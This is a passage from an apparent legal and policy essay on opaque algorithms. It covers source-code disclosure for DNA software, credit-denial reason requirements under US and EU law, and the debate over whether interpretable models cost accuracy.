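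The New Jersey Appellate Division considered the vendors' reply in detail in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Police had arrested Pickett after two officers saw a pair of men fire into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Some of the DNA on a revolver and a ski mask was too scarce or too mixed for traditional analysis, so the state used TrueAllele, a program that compares how well the data fit two theories: that the suspect contributed the DNA, and that an unrelated person did. TrueAllele linked Pickett to both objects.

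Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, defended keeping the program's source code secret on several grounds. At least ten other groups had developed similar software, and a leaked copy of the code would be valuable to them. The company had already published its method, let outsiders test the program online and supplied more than thirty validation studies and publications. The code was about 170,000 lines long, and Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish it.

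The argument about competition is serious because no court order can make a leaked secret confidential again. The argument about length is much weaker because it relies on complexity to justify secrecy and on a mistaken account of how engineers look for faults. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, had already reviewed the code of two other DNA programs and wanted to run TrueAllele's code as well as read it. Cybergenetics offered him a supervised session under video surveillance, in which he could take only handwritten notes and would automatically owe $1,000,000 for any breach.

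The validation studies are the vendors' best evidence, since a program's error rate matters more to a jury than how well its code is written. But Perlin's declaration did not mention that he and other current or former employees had taken part in the studies. Upturn, a group that works on justice and technology, also pointed out that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited. A new version can contain mistakes that studies of older versions can't rule out.

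The New Jersey Appellate Division ordered that Pickett be given access to TrueAllele's code and development records under a protective order. The court reasoned that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, not to hide relevant evidence from a defendant at a hearing on whether a new scientific method is reliable. A defendant must still show a "particularized need", and the judge should consider whether experts support the request, how specific it is and how to protect the company. This does not fully remove the circularity of the older tests, but Pickett could meet the standard with an expert's account of how such software can fail, without first finding an error in TrueAllele.

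The court relied on earlier reviews that had found mistakes. One concerned a breath-testing device in New Jersey, and the state's highest court later admitted the device's results with conditions. Another led New York City to abandon its own DNA program. The third example, TrueAllele's competitor STRmix, is disputed. STRmix (2021) published a correction within two weeks, saying that some of the outside groups' briefs had misdescribed its software. In a later case, prosecutors for the State of New Jersey denied that code review had revealed catastrophic errors in it. Still, disclosure under a protective order had let experts argue about particular errors, which nobody outside Cybergenetics had yet been able to do for TrueAllele.

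### A defence for landlords and lenders

In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to give secrecy nearly the opposite effect from the one it had in Houston. The Fair Housing Act allows claims of disparate impact, which means that a landlord or lender can be liable for a policy that falls more heavily on a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. HUD's proposal would have let a defendant defeat such a claim about an algorithmic model in any of three ways:

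- The defendant could list the model's main inputs and show that none was a close substitute for race or another protected trait, and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk.
- The defendant could show that a recognized third party had made or maintained the model, that the third party had chosen its inputs and methods, and that the defendant had used it as intended.
- A neutral expert could certify that the model was statistically sound and did not rely on such substitutes.

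HUD justified the second defence with a black box argument. A landlord who buys a scoring product may not know which factors the vendor chose or why, and so may be unable to defend the model. HUD thought the tenant should sue the vendor instead.

Housing groups and technology researchers objected to all three defences. Checking inputs one at a time misses their combined effect, since a postcode and a shopping habit might each be weak evidence of an applicant's race but much stronger evidence together. A model can also predict defaults accurately and still exclude more people from one group than an equally accurate alternative would. The most damaging objection was to the second defence, which would have protected the landlords who knew least about their own screening and so given landlords a reason to buy a secret product without asking how it worked. A rejected tenant would then have to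 pursue a company she had never dealt with, which might deny that housing law applied to it.

HUD was probably right that many landlords can't explain a vendor's score, but that doesn't support its conclusion. These landlords can still count how many applicants they turn away from each group, ask the vendor for test results, or require the vendor by contract to help defend a lawsuit. The legal question was about the effect of a policy the landlord had chosen.

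HUD dropped the three defences from its final rule in September 2020 and replaced them with a broader defence for policies meant to predict an outcome. That defence depended on whether the predicted outcome itself had a disparate impact. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the rule the following month, before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD restored its 2013 standard, which has no special defence for algorithms. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to move away from disparate impact enforcement, and in January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact regulation and leave the matter to the courts. Deleting it would weaken claims against every kind of screening, opaque or transparent.

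### Evidence made by machines

In a Washington murder trial, the defence, rather than the prosecution, wanted to use software that nobody in court could examine. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting that a bystander had filmed for ten seconds on a phone. His expert sharpened the blurred footage with a commercial AI tool from Topaz Labs. According to *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the state's expert testified that the new version had 16 times as many pixels as the original and had altered shapes and colours. The defence expert did not know which videos Topaz had used to train the tool, and agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

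Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the AI-enhanced video on March 29, 2024. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* calls this the first major ruling on such video. He found that forensic video analysts had not reviewed or accepted the method and could not reproduce its results. Gizmodo quotes his objection to "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Publishing the code would have answered only part of this, because the added pixels would still have been the tool's estimates and the jury already had the original film.

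The burden of proof explains much of the difference between Puloka's case and the older breath-test cases. Puloka was offering evidence and had to show that experts in the field accepted his method, so what his expert didn't know counted against him. The Florida and Arizona defendants were challenging evidence and had to show why they needed the code, so what they didn't know also counted against them. Neither Puloka nor these defendants could see inside the software, and they all lost.

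Federal judges have considered a general rule for machine-generated evidence. Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It does not clearly cover a party who offers a machine's output without an expert, for instance through a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to that output. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee that drafts the rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

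More than 70 written comments followed, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Some said the problem had not yet arisen, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said it was already arising, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) printed a redraft limited to artificial intelligence. The redraft would require advance notice and, except in unusual circumstances, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

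The note attached to the redraft deals with secrecy and complexity separately. On secrecy, judges should consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system, for example through research licences. On complexity, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that the method has not been proved reliable. The party offering the evidence could still overcome this by having an expert describe the training and show a low error rate, for instance from validation studies. That is a sensible compromise, but the note describes the problem poorly when it says the machine "has developed the ability to program itself", because people design and run the training procedure.

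Even if adopted, the rule would bind only federal courts. A federal case like *Pickett*, in which an expert testified, would instead fall under Rule 702. The rule would also not help a defendant in Loomis's position, because the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

The proposed rule looks unlikely to be adopted soon. In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the redraft for a second round of comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away at the earliest. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to hear from technology experts on whether the rule was needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

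## Duties to give reasons for credit and other automated decisions

A lender that uses a complex model may be unable to explain why it refused someone credit, because its own staff do not know. Laws in the United States and the European Union still require reasons for many such decisions. Some people have inferred that these laws prevent lenders from using neural networks, and others that the duty to give reasons must be relaxed when a model is too complicated to explain.

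### The American notice

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and in 1976 it added a duty to give reasons. A lender that refuses an application, closes an account or worsens its terms must send the applicant an adverse action notice, which either gives the specific reasons or explains how to obtain them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the detailed rules in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The reasons given must be the principal ones, and a lender can't satisfy the rule by writing that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Most lenders use reason codes, short statements of a main factor, such as "length of employment".

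Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their rejections. It also wanted rejected applicants to be able to improve their credit standing or correct a mistake. Courts were enforcing the duty to explain long before machine learning was common in lending. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court held that the explanation "credit references are insufficient" gave a rejected car buyer too little information.

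The official interpretations of Regulation B, printed in the CFPB's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014), require a lender to name the factors it actually scored, but not to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender may give "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. A lender could therefore comply even if nobody understands how its model works, as long as it can accurately identify the factors that mattered most.

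An old view in the credit industry is that the duty to give reasons kept neural networks out of lending. Early use fits that view. In the early 1990s, banks were using neural networks to catch fraudulent card payments but mostly stayed with points systems for loan applications. Regulation B generally requires no notice when a card is declined at the till. But fraud detection also suited neural networks because banks had huge numbers of transactions to train them on and soon found out which ones were fraudulent.

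Lenders did not avoid AI completely. According to Barr (2025), the Federal Reserve governor Susan Phillips noted its use in consumer loan underwriting as early as 1997. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax launched a neural network for credit scoring in which each input can push the score in only one direction, which makes reason codes much easier to produce. The invented lender's network, where another loan could count for or against an applicant, would violate that restriction. The notice rules seem to have affected which networks lenders built more than whether they built them at all.

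### One refusal, two main reasons

Even a simple model can leave the main reason for a refusal in doubt. Suppose a lender awards points for three things and approves anyone with at least 60. An applicant scores 50, and the lender has the following averages on file:

| | Payment history | Debt compared with income | Time in current job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 18 | 12 | 50 |
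| Average of applicants who scored 60 to 62 | 24 | 26 | 11 | 61 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 23 | 13 | 68 |

Under the official interpretations, a lender may find the main reason by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The main reason is the factor on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

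Compared with people who only just passed, this applicant is 8 points short on debt and 4 on payment history, so the main reason for her denial is debt. Compared with all applicants, she is 5 points short on debt and 12 on payment history, so the main reason is payment history. Every part of this model is visible and easy to follow. The answers differ because the lender is comparing her with different people. Neither reason is false, since ten more points on either factor would have got her the loan.

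The Act protects lenders who rely in good faith on an official interpretation, so a lender that follows either method is covered. But the choice matters to the applicant. She might pay off a debt within months, while a late payment can stay on her credit report for seven years. If the late payment was recorded by mistake, a notice that mentions only debt gives her no reason to look for the error.

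The better notice gives both reasons, and the interpretations favour this because a lender may not leave out a principal reason. This works less well for a model with hundreds of inputs, because the two comparisons could produce quite different lists of four reasons, and the interpretations advise that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

A lender usually can't make either comparison as written with a neural network, because the network doesn't assign points to each input. The lender then has to use a post-hoc explanation method, which estimates after the decision how much each input contributed, often by changing inputs and recording how the score changes.

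The invented lender's network declined the applicant who had one other loan and no job changes. Two of the approved applicants each differ from this one in a single respect. The first has no other loan, so comparison with the first makes the loan the reason for the denial. The second has the same loan but changed jobs once, so comparison with the second makes the reason too few job changes. Because the lender need not say how a factor counted, its notice could read only "number of recent job changes". An applicant who had kept the same job all year would be baffled or assume the lender had made a mistake.

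The interpretations allow other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two standard comparisons. A lender probably could not show this if nobody can run the standard comparisons on its model.

### The CFPB's change of position

In July 2020, CFPB staff wrote that uncertainty about the rules "may be slowing" the adoption of AI in underwriting, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB publishes blog post on providing adverse action notices* (2020) reported. In their post, *Innovation spotlight*, they pointed out that the existing rules were flexible and, for example, let lenders name a factor without explaining its connection to creditworthiness. They invited lenders to test new notices under programmes that offered some protection from enforcement. They also listed problems they had not solved, including the accuracy of explanation methods when applied to deep learning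 and how to describe unusual data to consumers. Reg Report's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) reproduced the list.

Trade associations welcomed the emphasis on flexibility. The American Financial Services Association, which represents lenders, told its members in *CFPB Offers Assistance with Adverse Action Notices in Artificial Intelligence Underwriting* (2020) that the rules could accommodate even a process "inherently challenging to explain". That reading was generous, because the flexibility the CFPB described was for models whose main reasons are known but look odd, and it doesn't help a lender that cannot identify the reasons at all. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus, wrote that it had given the White House budget office the same message about flexibility earlier that year (CDIA, 2020).

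Five federal financial regulators, including the CFPB and the Federal Reserve, opened a joint consultation on AI in March 2021. They asked how lenders using AI could identify the reasons for a refusal, and whether Regulation B was clear enough about this. The consultation gave industry groups a chance to ask for the flexible reading in writing.

The CFPB, by then under a new director, Rohit Chopra, took the opposite course in May 2022. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with algorithms so complex that lenders cannot accurately identify their reasons for refusing an applicant. The CFPB argued that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies to every credit decision, whatever technology the lender uses. A lender therefore may not use a model that leaves it unable to give those reasons, and a "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence.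 The CFPB said in a statement quoted in CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) that a lender keeps all its legal duties when it leaves decisions to such a model.

The CFPB did not ban neural networks. In a footnote, it accepted that lenders might rely on post-hoc explanations, but warned that these only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check how accurate they are. The circular gave no test for this, so a lender with a good approximation still had to guess how good was good enough. (Whether an explainable model must also be a less accurate one is a separate dispute.)

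The legal reasoning is hard to fault. Congress wrote no exception for complicated methods, and such an exception would reward lenders for choosing models they did not understand. Pasquale had made a similar proposal in a 2016 essay for the London School of Economics, suggesting that banks unable to explain a loan decision to customers should lose some of their government privileges. He quoted the chief executive of the lender Affirm, who was asked why the firm had made a particular loan and replied, "I wouldn't know." The law does not require reasons for granting a loan, but if Affirm had refused it, the executive would have been admitting a violation by giving the same answer.

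In September 2023 the CFPB went on to criticise vague reasons. Lenders had been ticking the nearest item on the checklist in Regulation B's sample form. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), published in the Federal Register the following April, the agency said that this was not enough if the item did not reflect the real reason. For instance, if a model turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. In an example that the Virginia Credit Union League passed on to its members, a lender that cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped could not just write "purchasing history".

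*CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), a post on the law firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, describes the CFPB document as openly suspicious of AI. That may be right, but the court in *Fischl* had objected to a vague stock phrase forty years earlier, when a person made the decision.

### What still binds American lenders

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn in a single notice (CFPB, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). In its commentary on the notice, the National Consumer Law Center points out that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of them. The agency had adopted a general policy against issuing guidance. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" (quoted in America's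 Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*), but said that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The withdrawal did not give lenders complexity as an excuse. The circulars explained the CFPB's view of duties that come from the Act and Regulation B. Both of these laws remain in force, as do the official interpretations, which include two methods for choosing reasons. Consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents' reasoning in court, and NCLC (2025) gives advice on how to do so. The CFPB's archived 2020 post includes a warning that its account of the rules is incomplete and still refers readers to the withdrawn 2022 circular.

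The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule removes disparate impact claims, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are challenging the rule in court (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

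At the end of 2026, an American lender must still give specific and accurate reasons, however complex its model, but the CFPB is now less likely to pursue a lender that gives poor ones. Rejected applicants can sue, and other regulators retain their powers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). According to the same article, if a report from an outside company, such as a record of past rent payments, contributed to a refusal, the lender must also name that company, whether its model is simple or complex.

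States are adding their own duties. Colorado's Department of Law has adopted rules on automated decisions that cover loan servicing and debt collection as well as new loans. The rules also set out when a company may decline a customer's request for human review (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, December 2, 2026).

Human review is a weaker substitute for reasons than it appears. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argued that people who receive the output of an inscrutable tool cannot tell whether it has overlooked something relevant, and so have no sensible basis for departing from it. A loan officer who sees only "decline" may know that the applicant has just inherited a house, but not whether the model's output already reflects that.

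### The dispute over a European right to explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers automated decisions in general, not just those about credit. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

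In the GDPR, the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which says people should be able to obtain an explanation of an automated decision. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not create rights by themselves. In 2016 the researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation", and the phrase became widely used.

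Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR all use the words "logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 deal with what a company must tell people when it collects their data, before there is a decision to explain. There, the words could only refer to the system in general, and they should mean the same in Article 15. Legislators had also considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital.

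Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what it was based on. Their argument was stronger on the purpose of the law, while Wachter and her colleagues' was stronger on its drafting history. Until a court settled the question, companies had little reason to volunteer more than a general description.

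### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a woman a credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore first had to decide whether the decision was SCHUFA's or the lender's.

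In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise, there could have been a gap in applicants' protection, because the lender makes the decision but does not know how the agency calculated the score, while the agency knows but could deny having made a decision. HUD's abandoned defence for landlords who bought a vendor's model would have created a similar gap in American housing law.

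In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what companies must disclose about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already complied, so CK went back to court.

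An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert thought the company would also have to list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

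The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The judges reasoned that people cannot contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had argued much the same, and the ruling largely settled the scholars' dispute in their favour.

But the Court did not adopt the expert's list. It said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies the duty, because an ordinary person could not follow them. A company must still give an explanation, however complex the calculation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the result used against her differed from the favourable one it had shown her.

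The remark about complexity matches the CFPB's 2022 position, though the case did not seriously test that position. Dun & Bradstreet objected on grounds of secrecy, and the expert who proposed handing over the formula evidently thought the model could be understood.

The Court's suggestion also makes the duty easier for the operator of a neural network to meet than the remark implies. The operator can find out what would have changed a result by altering the inputs and running the network again, without understanding its weights. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed explanations of this kind in 2017 for that reason. But many different changes may each have altered the result, and the operator can choose which to disclose. The invented lender could truthfully tell its declined applicant that having no other loan would have led to approval, without mentioning that one job change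 would have done the same. Only the second explanation would make an applicant or a regulator ask whether the model made sense.

On trade secrets, the Court rejected both automatic secrecy and automatic disclosure. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule of that kind. A company that claims secrecy must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. (The Vienna court's questions used "black box" for this confidential procedure, so that the phrase for once described a remedy.)

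This gives applicants a way to overcome a bare claim of secrecy, an option Loomis did not have. But it may be less useful than the New Jersey court's order in *Pickett*, which let the defendant's own expert examine the program. In Europe, a judge may read the formula with nobody present who has an interest in finding its faults.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act will add a right to an explanation once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to credit scoring. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including creditworthiness assessments, recruitment and access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, as under the GDPR. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights may ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in it and of the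 main elements of the decision. The request goes to the organisation that used the system, which may know much less about it than the maker, so a bank that buys a model would be wise to secure the maker's help in the contract.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will add little for people in CK's position. It matters more when a human takes part in the decision. If a bank's loan officers weigh a score against other evidence, they may not draw on it strongly enough for Article 22 to apply, even after SCHUFA, but the bank would still owe the applicant an explanation under Article 86.

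## The argument that explanation costs accuracy

Critics of explanation rules often argue that the most accurate models are opaque. If they are right, lenders limited by law to models they can explain will lose more money on bad loans, and a similar law in medicine will cause more deaths. The argument holds only if an opaque model does the job better and the law would stop people from using it. The second condition depends on what the law requires. A rule that only requires an explanation after the decision leaves the model unchanged, but a rule requiring an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, may force a switch to a less accurate model.

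### Hinton's surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made the argument with a hypothetical on Twitter on February 20, 2020. He asked readers to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between a human surgeon who cures 80 percent of patients and a black box AI surgeon that cures 90 percent but can't explain how it works. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

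On those figures, a ban would mean 100 fewer cures in every 1,000 operations, a large loss in exchange for an explanation. Hinton also thinks we hold machines to a higher standard than ourselves. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he gives the example that people can recognise a handwritten number without being able to explain how.

The example is persuasive largely because Hinton supplies the cure rates. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, a Chilean article whose title calls the choice a misleading dichotomy, makes the preference depend on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient. Some invented figures show why this matters:

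| | 900 typical patients | 100 unusual patients | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured by the AI surgeon | 855 (95%) | 45 (45%) | 900 (90%) |
| Cured by the human surgeon | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

An unusual patient should choose the human, but needs the cure rate for similar people to know that. A hospital can calculate this rate by counting outcomes, without explaining how the model works. But someone has to think of counting that group separately, and patients differ in too many ways for anyone to check every combination. This limit is a better reason for wanting to see inside a medical model than general unease about machines.

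### Aspirin, lithium and untested software

In a 2015 article, "Black-Box Medicine", the law professor Nicholson Price gave that name to the use of opaque models in medicine. Price thought these models could use relationships in patients' data that were too complicated for anyone to state, but worried that companies had too little incentive to collect the data and validate the models.

The philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring explanations in 2019, mainly because doctors already use treatments nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still not sure why it works. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until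 clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concluded that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, testing whether something works matters more than explaining it. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

The comparison with drugs is good but incomplete, because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's output depends on how each hospital records its data. One network that read chest X-rays relied on the word "portable" in the images, which described the X-ray machine rather than the patient. A model that relies on such cues can do well in tests at one hospital and fail at another.

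London's answer to this, which people who borrow the argument tend to leave out, is that regulators should confine each system to the specific tasks for which it has been validated, and that developers should first compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure what happens to patients. This would replace the demand for explanation with a demand for trreal-world trial evidence, which is expensive to produce and which few developers have produced so far. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only 34 had links to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Not every device needs a trial of that kind, but for most of them nobody could supply a figure like the 90 percent that Hinton's example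 assumes.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, but the project team judged them too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, which is essentially a points system.

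The reason was that a different, readable system had learned from the data that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that labelled them low-risk might have led doctors to send them home. The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. The team knew how to correct the asthma problem in a network, but not how to find other problems that might need correcting.

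Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. A generalised additive model (GAM) has one curve for each factor. Each curve gives a number of risk points, and the model adds them up. A fever above 41.5°C, for instance, adds at least one point, and one point would raise a patient's risk of death from 10 percent to about 23 percent. A GA2M also includes some pairs of factors, and a person can inspect each pair as a coloured grid. One such pair would be enough to reproduce the invented lender's four decisions, where the effect of a loan depended on job changes.

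The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They ran the same comparison on a much larger set of records to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
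| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable GA2M came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The table includes no neural network, which is a real gap. The paper says the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M. On another pneumonia dataset, the networks beat logistic regression by much more, 0.86 to 0.77, but the paper does not report a GA2M score for it.

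The GA2M had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see it and set the asthma curve to zero. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The original team had missed both of these patterns. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, Caruana explains that the readable system of the 1990s had learned no rule about chest pain, so nothing had drawn attention to it.

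London replies that the asthma prediction was correct, because asthmatic patients did die less often under the care they were getting. The mistake was using it to decide who could do without that care, which records of treated patients can't show, whether or not the model is readable. London is right, but someone still has to notice the mistake. The asthma pattern would have improved the model's score on more records from the same hospitals, because those patients had been in intensive care too. A clinical trial might have exposed the problem, but only after doctors had sent some asthmatic patients home, so reading the model was a cheaper and safer way to find it.

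### Where readable models keep up

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that it is a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. People often quote this without its main qualification, which is that Rudin was chiefly writing about tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet with a meaningful heading on each column, such as age or number of convictions.

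Rudin's examples are strong within that range. Three rules predicted re-offending in Broward County about as well as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest where entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, interpretable models did just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the results helped the team correct its data, which improved the predictions by more than that.

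Rudin also offered a reason to expect this. Many different models usually fit a limited set of records about equally well. In the lender example, two different networks fitted the four applicants, and so did the rule "decline anyone with exactly one mark". If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. The argument doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists or explain how to find one, which can be a very hard computing problem.

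Recent work on tabular data mostly supports Rudin, though it finds a small loss of accuracy that the word "myth" does not suggest. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models are still competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly on small datasets, and that boosted decision trees generally beat deep networks. But a model that adds up hundreds of trees is also hard to follow. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable, which matched the black boxes on some datasets and was slightly less accurate on others. It also beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset, so those models had been losing some accuracy.

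Some of the accuracy credited to readable models belongs to models that people can't really read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the grids in a GA2M are often so irregular that no practitioner could check them against what is known about the subject. Koike forced the grids into simple shapes and tested the resulting model on six standard datasets. Its accuracy was comparable to an ordinary GAM's and approached a GA2M's.

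Images are different, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Theodoros Evgeniou of the business school INSEAD told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that black boxes were "by far the best AI model in terms of accuracy in medical imaging", though the gap was small on simpler data. Rudin accepts that deep learning made major gains in vision, but proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with examples from its training. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. They show which parts matched but not why two patches count as similar, so they are only partly interpretable. The gap is wider still for language, because nobody has made a short list of rules or a set of curves that can do what a large language model does.

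Rudin's proposed law would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Hinton's hypothetical AI surgeon would stay legal, because his example includes no interpretable alternative that cures 90 percent of patients. It is hard to decide how small a difference in performance counts as equal, and who must look for an interpretable model. Rudin's weaker proposal would avoid most of this difficulty by requiring only that anyone introducing a black box report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. These reports would also supply evidence that both sides usually lack.

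### Explain it or submit it to the FDA

Congress had already written a version of this choice into American law. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on December 13, 2016, took some software that advises clinicians out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the FDA's device rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. Software must meet four conditions:

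- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from testing and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
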